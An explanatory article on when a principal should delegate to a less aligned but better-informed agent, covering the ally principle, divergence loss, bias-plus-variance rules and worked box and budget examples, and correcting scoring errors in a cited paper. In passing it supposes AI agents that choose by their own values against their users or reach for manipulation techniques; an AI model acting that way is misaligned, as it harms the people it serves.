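# Choosing a less aligned agent for its better information or wider options

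## What is being compared when one agent is better aligned and another better placed to decide?

To delegate is to hand a decision to someone else. When an investor delegates the choice of where to put her savings, it is not obvious whether she should pick a friend who wants for her exactly what she wants but knows little about markets, or a professional adviser who knows markets well but earns commission on some of the products he sells.

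Economists, political scientists and decision theorists have mostly studied this choice in settings where more people have a stake in it. Park and Squintani's *The Choice of Political Advisors* (2024) models a leader who must balance political alignment, competence and diversity of perspective when choosing advisers. Legislatures face a similar problem when they decide which agency should write detailed rules. More recently, the candidates have included machines. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood's *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) starts with people who delegate to virtual assistants or autonomous vehicles, and treats a machine's failure to act on its user's preferences as a distinct problem, called control.

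### The terms of the choice

The principal is the person or body that chooses who decides. The agent is the person, organisation or machine chosen to decide. The state of the world means the facts that affect the result and that the principal does not know for certain, such as how interest rates will move next year.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines these notions generally enough to cover almost any case. An option, which the paper calls an "act", is a rule that assigns a consequence to every state. Buying a bond fund, for example, leads to a gain if rates fall and a loss if they rise. A utility function assigns a number to every consequence, with higher numbers for those its owner likes more. The principal has one utility function, u, and the agent may have another, v, so the two can score the same consequence differently.

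The principal does not know the state, so she judges an option a by its expected utility, Σ π(ω) · u(a(ω)), summed over the states ω. Here π(ω) is the probability she gives to state ω, and u(a(ω)) is her utility from the result of a in that state. An agent with some information about the state will choose differently in different states, so to evaluate delegation she replaces the fixed option a with whatever the agent would choose in each state. The probabilities and utilities are still the principal's, and the agent's beliefs and desires matter only through their effect on its choices.

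Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two states that the principal thinks are equally likely. One bet pays 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other bet pays the reverse. If she decides for herself, she expects 0 from either bet. An agent with the same utilities would assign probability 0.8 to the first state if it were the true one and 0.9 to the second if that were true, so the agent would pick the winning bet in both cases. Going by its own probabilities, the agent would expect to win 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The principal expects 1 from letting the agent decide, and that is the figure to compare with the 0 she expects from deciding herself.

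### Better information and wider reach

An agent can be better placed than a rival by knowing more or by being able to do more.

An agent knows more when it has a better signal. A signal is any observation whose probability depends on the state, such as a test result, a market report, or a hunch with a track record. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe the less informed agent as an amateur who cannot tell apart some states that an expert can. A signal can also be better because it is wrong less often about the same states.

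The standard general definition of "more informative" comes from the statistician David Blackwell. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, applies it to signals with two possible results about a yes-or-no state. Each result leaves the observer with a revised probability of "yes". One signal is more informative than another if, whatever the starting probability, the interval between its two revised probabilities strictly contains the other signal's interval. Anyone who chooses for herself does at least as well with the more informative signal, whatever the decision problem and whatever her values. This guarantee does not extend to a principal on whose behalf someone else chooses.

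Many pairs of signals can't be ranked in this sense. Suppose half of all patients have a disease. One test never gives a false alarm but misses half the cases, so a positive result raises the probability of disease to 1 and a negative one lowers it to 1/3. Another test catches every case but gives a false alarm for half of the healthy patients, so a positive result raises the probability to 2/3 and a negative one lowers it to 0. Neither range, 1/3 to 1 or 0 to 2/3, contains the other. Which test makes a doctor better informed depends on the decision the patient faces and on which mistake would be worse for her.

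Herrmann and colleagues use the term "reach" for what an agent can do. It includes the options the agent has in a given problem (the adviser can buy funds that do not take private clients) and the problems the agent will come across at all (other professionals bring him deals that the friend would never hear of). Their examples for AI systems are manipulation techniques that people lack and high-stakes automated negotiations that people would not have entered. As these examples suggest, wider reach can bring worse possibilities as well as better ones. A principal who acquires an extra option herself can leave it unused, but she cannot count on an agent to do so.

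### Ways of being less aligned

Value divergence is a difference between what the agent and the principal want, given the same facts. If an adviser recommends gold because he expects the price to rise, and his client expects it to fall, they disagree about the facts. If he would sell her the gold even knowing that the price will fall, his values diverge from hers. Values can diverge without bad intent. Herrmann and colleagues mention financial advisers whose fees their clients would rather not pay, and doctors who spend less time on a case than the patient would like.

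Models differ considerably in how the divergence between principal and agent is defined, and the definition affects how much of the agent's knowledge benefits the principal.

The simplest form of misalignment is a constant bias. Anesi and Seidmann take it from the economist Bengt Holmström's model of delegation, in which the decision is a number d and the principal's ideal decision equals the state t, apart from a change of scale. Her loss is (d − t)², and the agent's loss is (d − t − b)². If t is the budget a project needs, the agent always wants b more than that. His preferred decision still moves one for one with the state, so if he is fully informed and free to choose, his decision reflects everything he knows about the state but is always off by b.

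The bias may also vary with the state, as in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which measures expected harm by the average squared bias. By that measure, a system off by 1 in every state is as bad as one off by 10 in one state out of a hundred and perfect in the rest. A user who tried each system a few times would probably form very different opinions of them.

Often the agent shares all of the principal's goals and weighs them differently. Xu's example is the child protection service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment and, unless the score is high enough to settle the matter, a social worker decides whether to investigate. Xu supposes that the worker investigates too seldom, because investigating costs him effort. Two errors are possible, a missed case and a needless investigation. It is best to investigate once the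 probability of maltreatment exceeds

cost of a needless investigation ÷ (cost of a needless investigation + cost of a missed case).

Suppose the service counts a missed case as four times as bad as a needless investigation. Its threshold for investigating is then a probability of 20 per cent. A worker who counts them as equally bad has a threshold of 50 per cent. The two disagree only about reports that fall between these thresholds, in what Xu calls the disagreement interval. They would agree about any report if they knew for certain what had happened to the child.

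A different attitude to risk has the same property. Herrmann and colleagues describe a closed box that holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. The principal values money in proportion to its amount, so she expects to lose $12.50 on average by opening the box and leaves it shut. The agent values each sum at its square root, keeping the minus sign for the loss: −20, 5, 10 and 15. Those values average 2.5 (calculated from the paper's numbers), so he would open the box with the same information she has. The paper calls his attitude risk-averse, but here it makes him more willing to gamble than she is, because taking square roots shrinks the big loss more than it shrinks the gains. But both prefer more money to less, so if the agent knew what was in the box he would do as she would wish, whereas a constant bias would remain however much he knew.

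Some agents do not care about the state at all. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, have in mind financial advisers who recommend whatever pays the higher commission, and prosecutors who want a favourable ruling whether or not the defendant is guilty. In their opening example, a policy maker can keep the status quo, worth 0 to him, or adopt a mild or an aggressive policy. Each new policy is suitable in one of two equally likely states, where it is worth 1 to him, and is worth −3 in the other. His adviser knows the state but always likes the aggressive policy best. If he let her choose, her knowledge would not affect her choice. She would choose the aggressive policy every time, and he could expect ½ · 1 + ½ · (−3) = −1 (again a calculation from the paper's payoffs).

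The least aligned agents have aims opposed to the principal's. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) covers the whole range by measuring alignment as the correlation, across projects, between each project's value to the principal and its value to the agent. At a correlation of 1, they rank the projects identically. At 0, the agent's favourite is no better for the principal, on average, than a project picked at random, and at −1 it is the worst one for her. An agent at −1 is more dangerous to the principal when he is better informed, because he is better able to find the option that hurts her most.

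### The ally principle

Under the ally principle in political science, a principal should delegate to the available agent whose preferences are closest to her own. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, reviews the models behind it. In the standard model, policies lie on a line and everyone has an ideal point, the outcome he or she likes best. The outcome depends on both the policy chosen and chance, whose effect the agents can foresee but the principal cannot. Any agent can therefore choose a policy that produces exactly his own ideal outcome. Since the principal likes outcomes less the further they are from her ideal point, she should choose the agent whose ideal point is nearest to hers.

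Xu proves a version of the principle for agents with an imperfect signal. One agent is more misaligned than another if his disagreement interval with the principal contains the other's and extends beyond it. If both agents receive the same signal, they hold the same belief after any result. They act alike for most beliefs and differ only when the belief falls in the extra stretch of the wider interval, where the less misaligned agent does what the principal would have done and the more misaligned agent does not. So the more misaligned agent is never better for her at any belief, and therefore is not better on average over the beliefs the signal might produce. The principle also does not seem to depend on risk aversion. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that few results in the delegation literature depend on risk aversion, and that many depend on a less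 noticed assumption, that the amount of uncertainty is the same whichever policy is adopted.

The name is also used for the rule that closer agents should get more freedom. Hu and Lei use it in this sense, and the rule fails in their model. It can fail even when the closer agent is the better choice. Jo points to work by Huber and McCarty on low-capacity agencies, in which the legislature gives more discretion to the more distant agency but would still be better off with the closer one. Most empirical tests are indirect. Researchers test whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive, and the results Jo collects are mixed. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less under divided government, while Volden found no such link in state welfare legislation between 1935 and 1996.

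The ally principle does not settle the choice between the friend and the adviser. Jo states in a footnote that the principal always prefers the closest agent if the agents differ only in their ideological position, but that the principle does not hold if their capacities differ or if they are not fully informed. (Jo's own model adds another exception, agencies whose heads cannot fully control their staff.) Xu's argument compares two agents who hold the same belief, whereas the friend and the adviser would hold different beliefs in the same state of the market and choose from different lists of options. These differences do not in themselves favour the adviser, so the investor has to work out what she can expect from each of them.

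### What counts as better

The better-aligned alternative may be the principal herself. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, a person can delegate a decision to an AI system, pay a cost to learn the state of the world before deciding, or decide without learning it. In Jo's model, a legislature that keeps the decision must set policy knowing only how likely each outcome is. A principal who decides for herself doesn't have to worry that the agent's values differ from hers, but she gives up any information or options that only the agent has.

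Whoever the alternative is, the comparison is between expected outcomes. Suppose the investor judges that the adviser's choice would leave her 300 pounds better off than the friend's in eight of ten equally likely states of the market, and 1,000 pounds worse off in the other two. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the adviser is worth (8 × 300 − 2 × 1,000) ÷ 10 = 40 pounds more to her. She should still expect to wish one time in five that she had asked her friend, which wouldn't by itself mean she chose badly. If losing 1,000 pounds would hurt her more than in proportion, her utilities should already reflect that, and the friend might be the better choice. She may also be unsure how far the commission sways the adviser, in which case she has to average over the things he might want as well as the states of the market.

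## How is the loss from diverging values weighed against the gain?

The investor can split what she expects from each candidate into two amounts. An agent's potential value is the expected utility she would get if the agent used its information and options wholly by her values. Its divergence loss is what she loses because the agent in fact chooses by its own. For any agent,

expected utility from delegating = potential value − divergence loss.

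So the less aligned agent is the better choice exactly when its lead in potential value exceeds its extra divergence loss. The investor's friend wants exactly what she wants, so he has no divergence loss. Suppose the adviser's knowledge of markets, used as the investor would use it, would earn her 500 pounds a year more than her friend's, but the adviser's interest in commission costs her 300 pounds a year. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she should choose the adviser, who leaves her 200 pounds a year better off than her friend would. If she decides for herself, there is no divergence loss either, and her potential value is what she expects from her own best choice.

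This rule is true by definition, because "divergence loss" means potential value minus the expected utility the investor actually gets. She can't use it to choose anyone until she has estimated both the potential value and the divergence loss. Separating the two is useful because estimating them takes different evidence. The adviser's past forecasts help her estimate how much his information could be worth to her, and his commission rates help her predict which funds he would sell her against her interest.

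If the agent draws the same conclusions from its evidence as she would, its potential value is the most she could get from that evidence, and the divergence loss cannot be negative. Misreading the evidence lowers the agent's potential value, and diverging values may then partly make up for the mistake. For example, an adviser who is too pessimistic about shares might serve her better if he earned commission on the shares she buys.

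Political scientists have long studied a similar trade-off in legislatures. Congress writes some laws in great detail and leaves the details of others to agencies. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Asymmetric Information, Delegation, and the Structure of Policy-Making*, analyse this as a trade-off between informational and distributive effects. Roughly, a well-informed agency can write rules that work better, but it can also steer the benefits towards the people it favours.

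Economists have a related concept, residual loss, from Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 work on agency costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Jensen and Meckling counted three such costs: what the principal spends monitoring the agent, what the agent spends binding itself, and the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those the principal would have made. This last cost, the residual loss, is broader than divergence loss because an agent that shares its principal's interests can still decide differently if it has different information. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an AI agent that relies on a vendor's web page its principal would have rejected as a source. In the terms used here, that mistake lowers the agent's potential value, and giving the agent better values would not correct it.

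### A box worth opening

Herrmann and colleagues give a simple example. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice, the principal, can open it and receive what it holds, or leave it shut and receive nothing. Opening is worth 2 to her on average, so if she decides for herself, she always opens it.

Bob, the agent, sees one of the two values that are not in the box before he decides. His utility from opening also differs from Alice's by a constant. It is equally likely to be 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, and she does not know which. The 4 might be a commission on every box opened, and the 3 might be the trouble of opening it. (If the constant applied to leaving the box shut as well, it would not affect any of his choices. In the paper's calculations it applies only to opening.)

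There are twelve equally likely combinations of the value in the box, the value Bob sees and the constant, so it is convenient to count in twelfths. Alice's own expectation of 2 is 24/12. Bob's choices depend on the value he rules out:

| Bob rules out | The box holds | Average for Alice | By Alice's values | Bob with +4 | Bob with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 or 8 | 5.5 | open | opens | opens |
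| 3 | −5 or 8 | 1.5 | open | opens | leaves it shut |
| 8 | −5 or 3 | −1 | leave shut | opens | leaves it shut |

Alice would change her mind in only one of the three cases. If she knew that the box did not hold 8, she would leave it shut and avoid an average loss of 1. This happens one time in three, so Bob's clue is worth 1/3, or 4/12, and his potential value is 28/12.

With the extra 4, Bob opens the box whatever his clue, so Alice gets the same 24/12 as without him, and the divergence loss is the whole 4/12. With the 3 taken off, Bob opens only when he has ruled out −5. He avoids the bad gamble on −5 or 3, but he also turns down the good one on −5 or 8, which is worth 1.5 to Alice and comes up a third of the time. She gets 22/12, and the divergence loss is 6/12. Averaged over the two possible Bobs, she gets 23/12 and the divergence loss is 5/12.

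Alice gains 4/12 from Bob's information and loses 5/12 from his values, so she should keep the decision, though the difference is only 1/12. These figures are recomputed from the paper's table of the twelve combinations.

The size of Bob's constant is a poor guide to Alice's loss. If it were between −1.5 and 1, he would make every decision as she would, and she would lose nothing from his different values. Above 1 he opens every time and she loses 4/12, whether the constant is 2 or 2,000. Between −5.5 and −1.5 she loses 6/12, and below −5.5 he never opens and she loses the full 28/12. To estimate the divergence loss, then, Alice has to know which of Bob's decisions his values would change, how often those decisions come up, and how much she loses from each change.

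Alice could skip this work and judge Bob by results. The longer version of the paper includes a similar experiment, in which Alice faces a series of boxes and a standard learning algorithm chooses each time whether she decides herself or delegates to Bob. The algorithm picks the option that has given better results so far, with a bonus for the one it has tried less. In preliminary simulations, it always settled on the better option if the payoffs did not vary much.

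In the box example, however, the payoffs vary a great deal compared with the difference Alice is looking for. She and Bob would each have to decide on roughly 27,000 separate boxes before the expected gap of 1/12 was twice its standard error (the typical size of a gap produced by chance). Even then she would know only Bob's overall worth. If his commission changed, she would have to start again, whereas someone who had estimated the two terms separately would need to revise only the divergence loss. As the paper acknowledges, trial and error is also a bad way to learn about decisions where one mistake would do great harm.

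### Scoring an agent by its errors

Alice will often have to choose between deciding herself and delegating to Bob before she knows which problem will come up. The theorems in the same paper are about delegating every possible problem to Bob. Herrmann and colleagues use a score for the more ordinary case, in which Alice only has to do well on average over the problems she is likely to meet.

The method is adapted from Konek's *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (2023), which measures how inaccurate a forecaster is by the gambles the forecast recommends. Every problem is a gamble that one can accept or refuse. Refusing pays 0, and accepting gamble g pays g(ω) in state ω. The ideal in any given state is to accept all the gambles that do not lose in that state and refuse the rest. One can fall short of this by accepting a gamble that loses (a type 1 error) or refusing a gamble that wins (a type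 2 error). The penalty for either error is the size of the gamble's payoff, so the penalty for missing a win of 100 is ten times as large as for missing a win of 10.

The score L is the average penalty:

L = Σ π(ω) ∫ |g(ω)| dμ(g), with the integral taken over the gambles decided wrongly in state ω.

Here π gives Alice's probabilities for the states, as before, and μ describes how likely each gamble is to come up. L is the expected size of the losses accepted plus the expected size of the wins missed.

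If Alice and Bob would face the same gambles, the one with the lower L has the higher expected payoff, by the same amount. This is because the expected payoff is the wins on offer minus L (the wins missed plus the losses accepted), and the wins on offer are the same for both. In the first box example, the wins on offer come to 44/12. Alice misses none of them but accepts losses of 20/12, so her L is 20/12. Bob accepts losses of only 10/12 but misses wins of 11/12, so his L is 21/12. The gap is 1/12, as before.

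Konek proves that, for this kind of penalty, someone who judges by her own probabilities expects the lowest penalty from accepting exactly the gambles that those probabilities recommend. She expects any other fixed list of gambles to do worse, unless it differs only on gambles that have no chance of coming up. So if Bob accepts the same gambles in every state, Alice will never expect him to do better than her. He can have a lower L only if the gambles he accepts depend on the state, which means he must have some information about it.

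It also matters that L gives equal weight to an accepted loss and a missed win of the same size. Konek considers penalties that weigh the loss more heavily. Such a penalty may suit other purposes, but minimising it would not in general maximise Alice's expected payoff, because her utilities already reflect how much losses hurt her.

L is not a fair way to compare Alice and Bob when they face different gambles, for instance because Bob can open boxes that Alice cannot. Someone who is offered more wins can also miss more of them, and so could have a higher L while earning more. Herrmann and colleagues therefore add G, the expected size of the wins taken, and compare agents by the net score S = L − G, where lower is better.

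This correction introduces a new error. The wins taken minus the losses accepted are already the expected payoff. L consists of the losses accepted and the wins missed, so subtracting G leaves

S = wins missed − expected payoff.

A missed win already lowers the expected payoff, and S counts it again. If two agents face the same gambles, a missed win therefore counts twice as much as an accepted loss of the same size. This biases S towards agents who accept too many gambles, so it can rank a worse agent above a better one.

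In the first box example, the bias doesn't change the ranking, because Alice, who opens every box, happens to be the better decider. By the definition of G, Alice's S is −24/12 and Bob's is −12/12. Alice is correctly ranked ahead, but by twelve times the true margin.

### The $50 fee

The bias does matter in the paper's other box example, where the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225. With no clue about the contents, Alice would leave the box shut, which is worth 0 to her, while Bob, with his square-root utilities, would open it. As before, Bob learns one value that is not in the box before he decides.

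If Alice had the clue herself, she would open the box only when it ruled out the −$400. That would happen one time in four, and the other three values average about $116.67, so Bob's potential value is 350/12, or about $29.17. Bob opens the box in that case too, but he also opens it when the clue rules out the $25. The box then holds −$400, $100 or $225, and Alice loses $25 on average. This also happens one time in four, so it costs her 75/12, or $6.25. Delegating to Bob is therefore worth 275/12 to her, or about $22.92, before any fee.

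Bob's clue protects Alice from the −$400. Herrmann and colleagues credit his risk aversion, which they say still lets her collect moderate gains. But with the same clue and her own values, Alice would never open a box that might hold −$400, and Bob sometimes does. His attitude to risk causes the loss from diverging values here, and he is worth choosing in spite of it.

In the main text of the paper, however, Alice pays Bob a fixed fee of $50 to make the decision. This turns her expected gain of $22.92 into an expected loss of $27.08, so she would do better to leave the box shut. She should pay him at most $22.92.

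In the appendix to the longer version, Alice pays the $50 fee only when Bob opens the box. He opens it half the time, so the fee averages $25 and Alice loses $25/12, or about $2.08, on average. She would break even at a fee of $45.83 per opening. These figures assume, as the appendix does, that the fee doesn't influence Bob. If he kept the $50 and cared about it, he would have a reason to open the box more often, and the loss from their diverging values would grow.

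Using the appendix's payoffs and the paper's definition of G, the scores come out as follows (recomputed, in dollars):

| | Alice never opens | Bob decides, $50 per opening |
|---|---|---|
| Losses accepted | 0 | 475/12 |
| Wins missed | 1,050/12 | 375/12 |
| Wins taken (G) | 0 | 450/12 |
| Expected payoff | 0 | −25/12 |
| L | 1,050/12 | 850/12 |
| S | 1,050/12 | 400/12 |

Bob has by far the lower S, although Alice loses money by delegating to him. L doesn't help either, because the fee has changed the payoffs: the wins on offer are 1,050/12 when Alice decides and only 825/12 when Bob does. Leaving the box shut scores badly on S because S counts every win Alice misses but not the −$400 she avoids. By the same measure, opening the box every time is better than never opening it, with an S of 12.5 against 87.5, even though it would lose her $12.50 on average.

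Alice can avoid the problem by comparing expected payoffs directly, counting the wins taken minus the losses accepted and any fee. This works whether or not she and Bob face the same gambles.

The scores printed in the paper differ from those in the table, and they also differ between the main text and the appendix. The main text gives Bob −700/12 and Alice −150/12, while the appendix gives Bob −400/12 and Alice 750/12. Both calculations count an avoided loss as a gain, which the definition of G does not allow. Counted that way, Alice's gain from never opening is 400/4, or 1,200/12, but the appendix writes it as 300/12, which accounts for the difference between her two scores. Bob's −700/12 in the main text is supposed to include the fee, but it is his score without the fee.

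When both deciders face the same gambles, counting avoided losses as gains removes the bias in S, because S then equals twice L minus a constant. The gap between the two scores in the main text, 550/12, is twice the $22.92 that Bob is worth before his fee. Alice can conclude from those scores that she should delegate to Bob if he works for free, but not that she should pay him $50.

The first box example contains a smaller error. It gives Bob's total gains as 32/12, but the paper's table gives 43/12 if avoided losses count as gains and 33/12 if they do not. Alice is the better decider either way. The version that Herrmann and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 leaves out the appendices and keeps the main text's scores for both examples and the claim that Alice should delegate despite the $50 fee.

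## How much misalignment can better information make up for?

In both box examples, Bob's clue gave him a higher potential value than Alice could reach without it. Extra information never lowers an agent's potential value, because free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses it to act on her own values. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage (1954) and I. J. Good (1967) with separate proofs of this.

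The proof takes two lines. Let a* be the option she would choose without the information, and let e be any piece of evidence she might receive:

max E[u(a) | e] ≥ E[u(a*) | e], for every e

Σ P(e) · max E[u(a) | e] ≥ Σ P(e) · E[u(a*) | e] = E[u(a*)]

The first line holds because a* is still available after she sees the evidence, so the best option is at least as good as a*. The second line averages over everything she might learn. Its left side is what she expects if she looks before choosing, and its right side is what she expects if she doesn't. Looking is strictly better if some evidence she might see would make her prefer another option to a*.

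The information has to be free in the broad sense that she gives up nothing she cares about to get it, and getting it doesn't change the facts her decision depends on. A buyer who has a painting valued before an auction might do worse than if she had bid without a valuation, because her rivals could notice her interest and bid more. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, objects that the conclusion is false as stated and examines what Good's proof presupposes. But the evidence need not be conclusive. Graves extends the result to evidence that only shifts her probabilities, such as a glimpse in poor light.

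The first line of the proof can fail when an agent chooses for her, because the option he likes best may be worse for her than a*. Better information can therefore raise both his potential value and his divergence loss, and whether she benefits depends on which rises more. In the simplest model of a biased agent, better information does not change the divergence loss.

### Squared bias plus residual variance

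Suppose a company's board must let one of two managers set the budget for a project. If the project needs t million pounds, each manager wants to spend t + b million, where b is that manager's constant bias. The board's loss from a budget of d million is (d − t)². Neither manager knows t exactly, but each has an estimate m, the average value of t given his evidence. He minimises his expected loss by setting the budget at m + b.

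The board's loss is then

(m + b − t)² = b² + 2b(m − t) + (m − t)².

On average the middle term is zero, because a manager who reads his evidence correctly overestimates t as much as he underestimates it. The average of the last term is the residual variance, the uncertainty about t that his evidence leaves. So

expected loss = bias² + residual variance.

The residual variance limits the manager's potential value, and the squared bias is his divergence loss.

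Suppose the first manager has a bias of 1 and a residual variance of 16, so his estimates are typically off by about 4 million. The second has a bias of 3 and a residual variance of 4. The expected loss is 1² + 16 = 17 with the first manager and 3² + 4 = 13 with the second, so the board should choose the second, although he wants to overspend by three times as much. His better information lowers the expected loss by 12, while his extra bias raises it by 8. He is the better choice until his bias reaches √13, or about 3.6.

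More generally, the largest bias the board should accept in the second manager is

√(first manager's bias² + first manager's variance − second manager's variance).

Because of the square root, each further improvement in information makes up for less additional bias. If the second manager's variance were 12, he would be the better choice up to a bias of about 2.2. At a variance of 4, the limit is 3.6, and if he knew t exactly, it would rise only to 4.1.

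A board that sets the budget itself has no bias, but its residual variance is the full variance of t. It should therefore leave the budget to a fully informed manager only if his bias is smaller than the standard deviation of t, which is roughly the size of the mistake the board would make on its own.

This also means that the case for the informed agent gets stronger as the board becomes less certain. Anesi and Seidmann call this the Uncertainty Principle. A principal who delegates fully to an expert loses b² however unpredictable the state is, while one who decides for herself loses more when the state is more unpredictable. They cite Volden's work on American states as strong empirical support. They add that the principle also seems to fit a 2007 study by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that firms in riskier environments are more likely to decentralise. Both are evidence about when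 principals delegate, but they don't show that the principals gained by it.

### When the two terms do not separate

The rule is convenient because the board can estimate the bias and the variance independently and add them. This depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that losses grow with the square of the distance. Suppose instead that the board and the manager each lose only the distance between the chosen budget and the one they want. If a fully informed manager has a bias of 1, the board loses 1. If a manager knows only that t is 6, 10 or 14, with equal probability, he would choose 10 without a bias, and the board would lose 8/3 on average. With a bias of 1 he chooses 11, and the board loses 3 on average. The bias adds only a third as much to the board's loss as it does with a fully informed manager, because aiming too high sometimes brings a poorly informed manager closer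 to the right budget.

The bias also has to be the same in every state. Suppose the project needs 9 or 11 million, with equal probability, and the manager overreacts to news: he wants to spend 7 million when it needs 9 and 13 million when it needs 11. If he can't tell the cases apart, his two biases cancel out, so he spends 10 million and the board loses 1. If he can, he is always off by 2 million and the board loses 4.

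The manager must also be free to choose any number. In the box examples, Bob could only open a box or leave it shut, so a change in his bias had no effect until it was large enough to change a decision.

If the manager misreads his evidence, his errors no longer average zero. If his estimates are too high by c on average, the board's expected loss is (b + c)² plus the variance of his errors. His misalignment b and his average error c therefore partly cancel out when they have opposite signs, as with the pessimistic adviser who earned commission on shares.

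Finally, the amount of uncertainty must not depend on the decision. Bendor and Meirowitz found that many results about delegation rely on this assumption. A manager who wants a bigger project than the board does may also be choosing a less predictable one, and then his bias also increases the variance.

### Closeness against competence

Jo credits Bendor and Meirowitz, among others, with finding that the ally principle depends on agents being fully informed and equally capable. Under the squared-distance rule, full information matters because it makes every agent's residual variance zero, so only their biases are left to compare.

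Anesi and Seidmann describe Bendor and Meirowitz's model of competence, in which an agent learns the state with probability q and otherwise knows only what the principal knows. With squared losses, the principal's expected loss from an agent with bias b is b² + (1 − q) × her own variance. If her variance is 16, the second manager could be someone who learns the right budget three times in four, and the first could be someone who never learns it. Among agents with the same bias, the principal always does at least as well with the one who has the highest q as with any other. Anesi and Seidmann report the corollary that she would never appoint a less competent agent of this kind unless he was also less biased.

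Incomplete information alone does not overturn the ally principle under the squared-distance rule. If two agents have the same evidence, the same variance is added to each agent's squared bias, so the closer agent is still the better choice. The closer agent can be the worse choice if the two also handle the remaining uncertainty differently, as Bob and Alice did with the box that might hold −$400.

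### When an expert is worse than an amateur

So far, better information has helped the principal whenever the bias was constant and losses were squared. Anesi and Seidmann found an exception. In their model, the principal lists the permitted decisions, and the agent picks one after seeing the state. Their example is a judge who tells a jury which verdicts it may reach. Judges do not let juries convict on a lesser charge as a compromise, because a jury that is too keen to reach some verdict would choose the lesser charge whenever the evidence was unclear.

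Anesi and Seidmann assume a finite number of equally likely, evenly spaced states, which they scale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four states, in which the right budget is 0, 10, 20 or 30. (These figures multiply theirs by 30, and the losses are recomputed.) If the manager's bias is 5 or less, the board can permit only those four budgets and he will pick the right one every time, because the next one up is at least as far from what he wants as the right one is. With a bias of 4, the board's loss would be 16 if he could choose freely, but it is zero here.

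If a manager who always knows the state has a bias of 12, he wants 12, 22, 32 or 42, depending on the state. The board's best list for him is 6, 18 and 26. He chooses 6 in the first state, 18 in the second and 26 in the other two. In each of the first two states he is indifferent between two neighbouring options and, by assumption, takes the lower one. The board's losses are 36, 64, 36 and 16, an average of 38.

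Now suppose the board appoints an amateur who has the same bias of 12 but cannot tell the first state from the second. In either of those states, he expects the right budget to be 5 and would like to spend 17. The best list for him is 7 and 27. He chooses 7 in the first two states and 27 in the other two, so the board loses 49, 9, 49 and 9, an average of 29. The board does better with the amateur, even though he has the same bias and knows less.

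Offering only 7 and 27 works with the amateur because of his ignorance, so the board can't get the same result by offering those options to the expert. In the second state, the expert would know that the right budget was 10, want 22, and choose 27 instead of 7, and the board's average loss would be 99. To stop him from choosing 27, the board has to add an option between 7 and 27, and it then loses 64 in that state.

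These results depend on the managers having to choose from the list. If both could choose freely, the squared-distance rule implies that the board's average loss would be 144 with the expert and 156.5 with the amateur. The board would then do better to set the budget at 15 itself, for an average loss of 125.

With four states, an amateur can beat the expert if the bias is between 8.75 and 20. Below that range, the expert makes nearly the decisions the board wants. Above it, no agent is worth consulting, so the board does best to fix the budget at 15. With fewer than four states, no amateur can beat the expert. If the right budget can be any number in a range, some amateur beats the expert whenever delegation is worthwhile.

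Anesi and Seidmann conclude that governments whose political appointees know less than career officials have not necessarily traded competence for loyalty. A less expert appointee with the same bias might serve the government better. They show that this can happen, depending on what the appointee doesn't know. An agent who is just uninformed some of the time, as in Bendor and Meirowitz's model, would have no such advantage. For biases between 15 and 20, both the government and the appointee do better if the appointee can't tell the first two states apart, so he may also prefer to know less. Anesi and Seidmann compare him with a defence lawyer who avoids asking her client detailed questions, because she would have to disclose any perjury he planned.

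The principal also needs to know the bias quite precisely. If the amateur's bias were 12.5 instead of 12, he would choose 27 from the list of 7 and 27 in every state, and the board's average loss would rise from 29 to 269. The expert's list also fails, but with a smaller loss of 158. A cautious board could offer the amateur 7 and 28, which works for any bias from 12 to 12.5 and gives a loss of 31.5.

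All of this is consistent with the ally principle. Anesi and Seidmann prove that when two agents have the same knowledge, the principal never does better with the more biased one.

### When learning more makes the agent worse

An agent's information can also hurt the principal when there is no list to design. Suppose a manager decides whether to launch a product, and there are two equally likely states. In the first, launching is worth 6 to both the company and the manager. In the second, it is worth 2 to the company but −2 to the manager, who would have to work through his holidays. Not launching is worth 0 to both in either state.

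If the manager doesn't know the state, he expects 2 from launching, so he launches, and the company expects 4. If he learns the state first, he launches only in the first state, and the company expects only 3. His potential value is 4 in both cases, because the company would want to launch whatever the state. The information wouldn't help a manager who shared the company's values, and here it raises the divergence loss from 0 to 1.

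The manager's information would help the company if it wanted him to cancel in the second state. If the company, like the manager, lost 2 from launching in that state, it would expect 2 from an uninformed manager and 3 from an informed one. Whether the company gains or loses from the information depends on whether it agrees with how he changes his decisions.

Xu works out when this happens for agents who would agree with the principal if they knew the state for certain. The child protection service investigates when the probability of maltreatment is above 20 per cent, and the social worker only when it is above 50 per cent. Suppose the service counts a missed case as a loss of 40 and a needless investigation as a loss of 10. The algorithm's score puts one report at 60 per cent, so both would investigate, at an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. The worker then reads the file and revises the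 probability up or down. The table shows what happens if the service leaves the decision to him (the numbers are invented to fit Xu's model).

| Worker's information | Probability after he sees the file | What he does | Expected cost to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% or 65%, equally likely | investigates either way | 4 |
| Moderate | 40% or 80%, equally likely | drops the case at 40% | 9 |
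| Strong | 15% (two times in five) or 90% | drops the case at 15% | 3 |

Each row gives the worker better information, in Blackwell's sense, than the row above, but the loss rises before it falls. Weak information never changes the worker's mind. With moderate information, he sometimes drops a case that the service would still investigate. With strong information, he drops only cases that the service would drop too.

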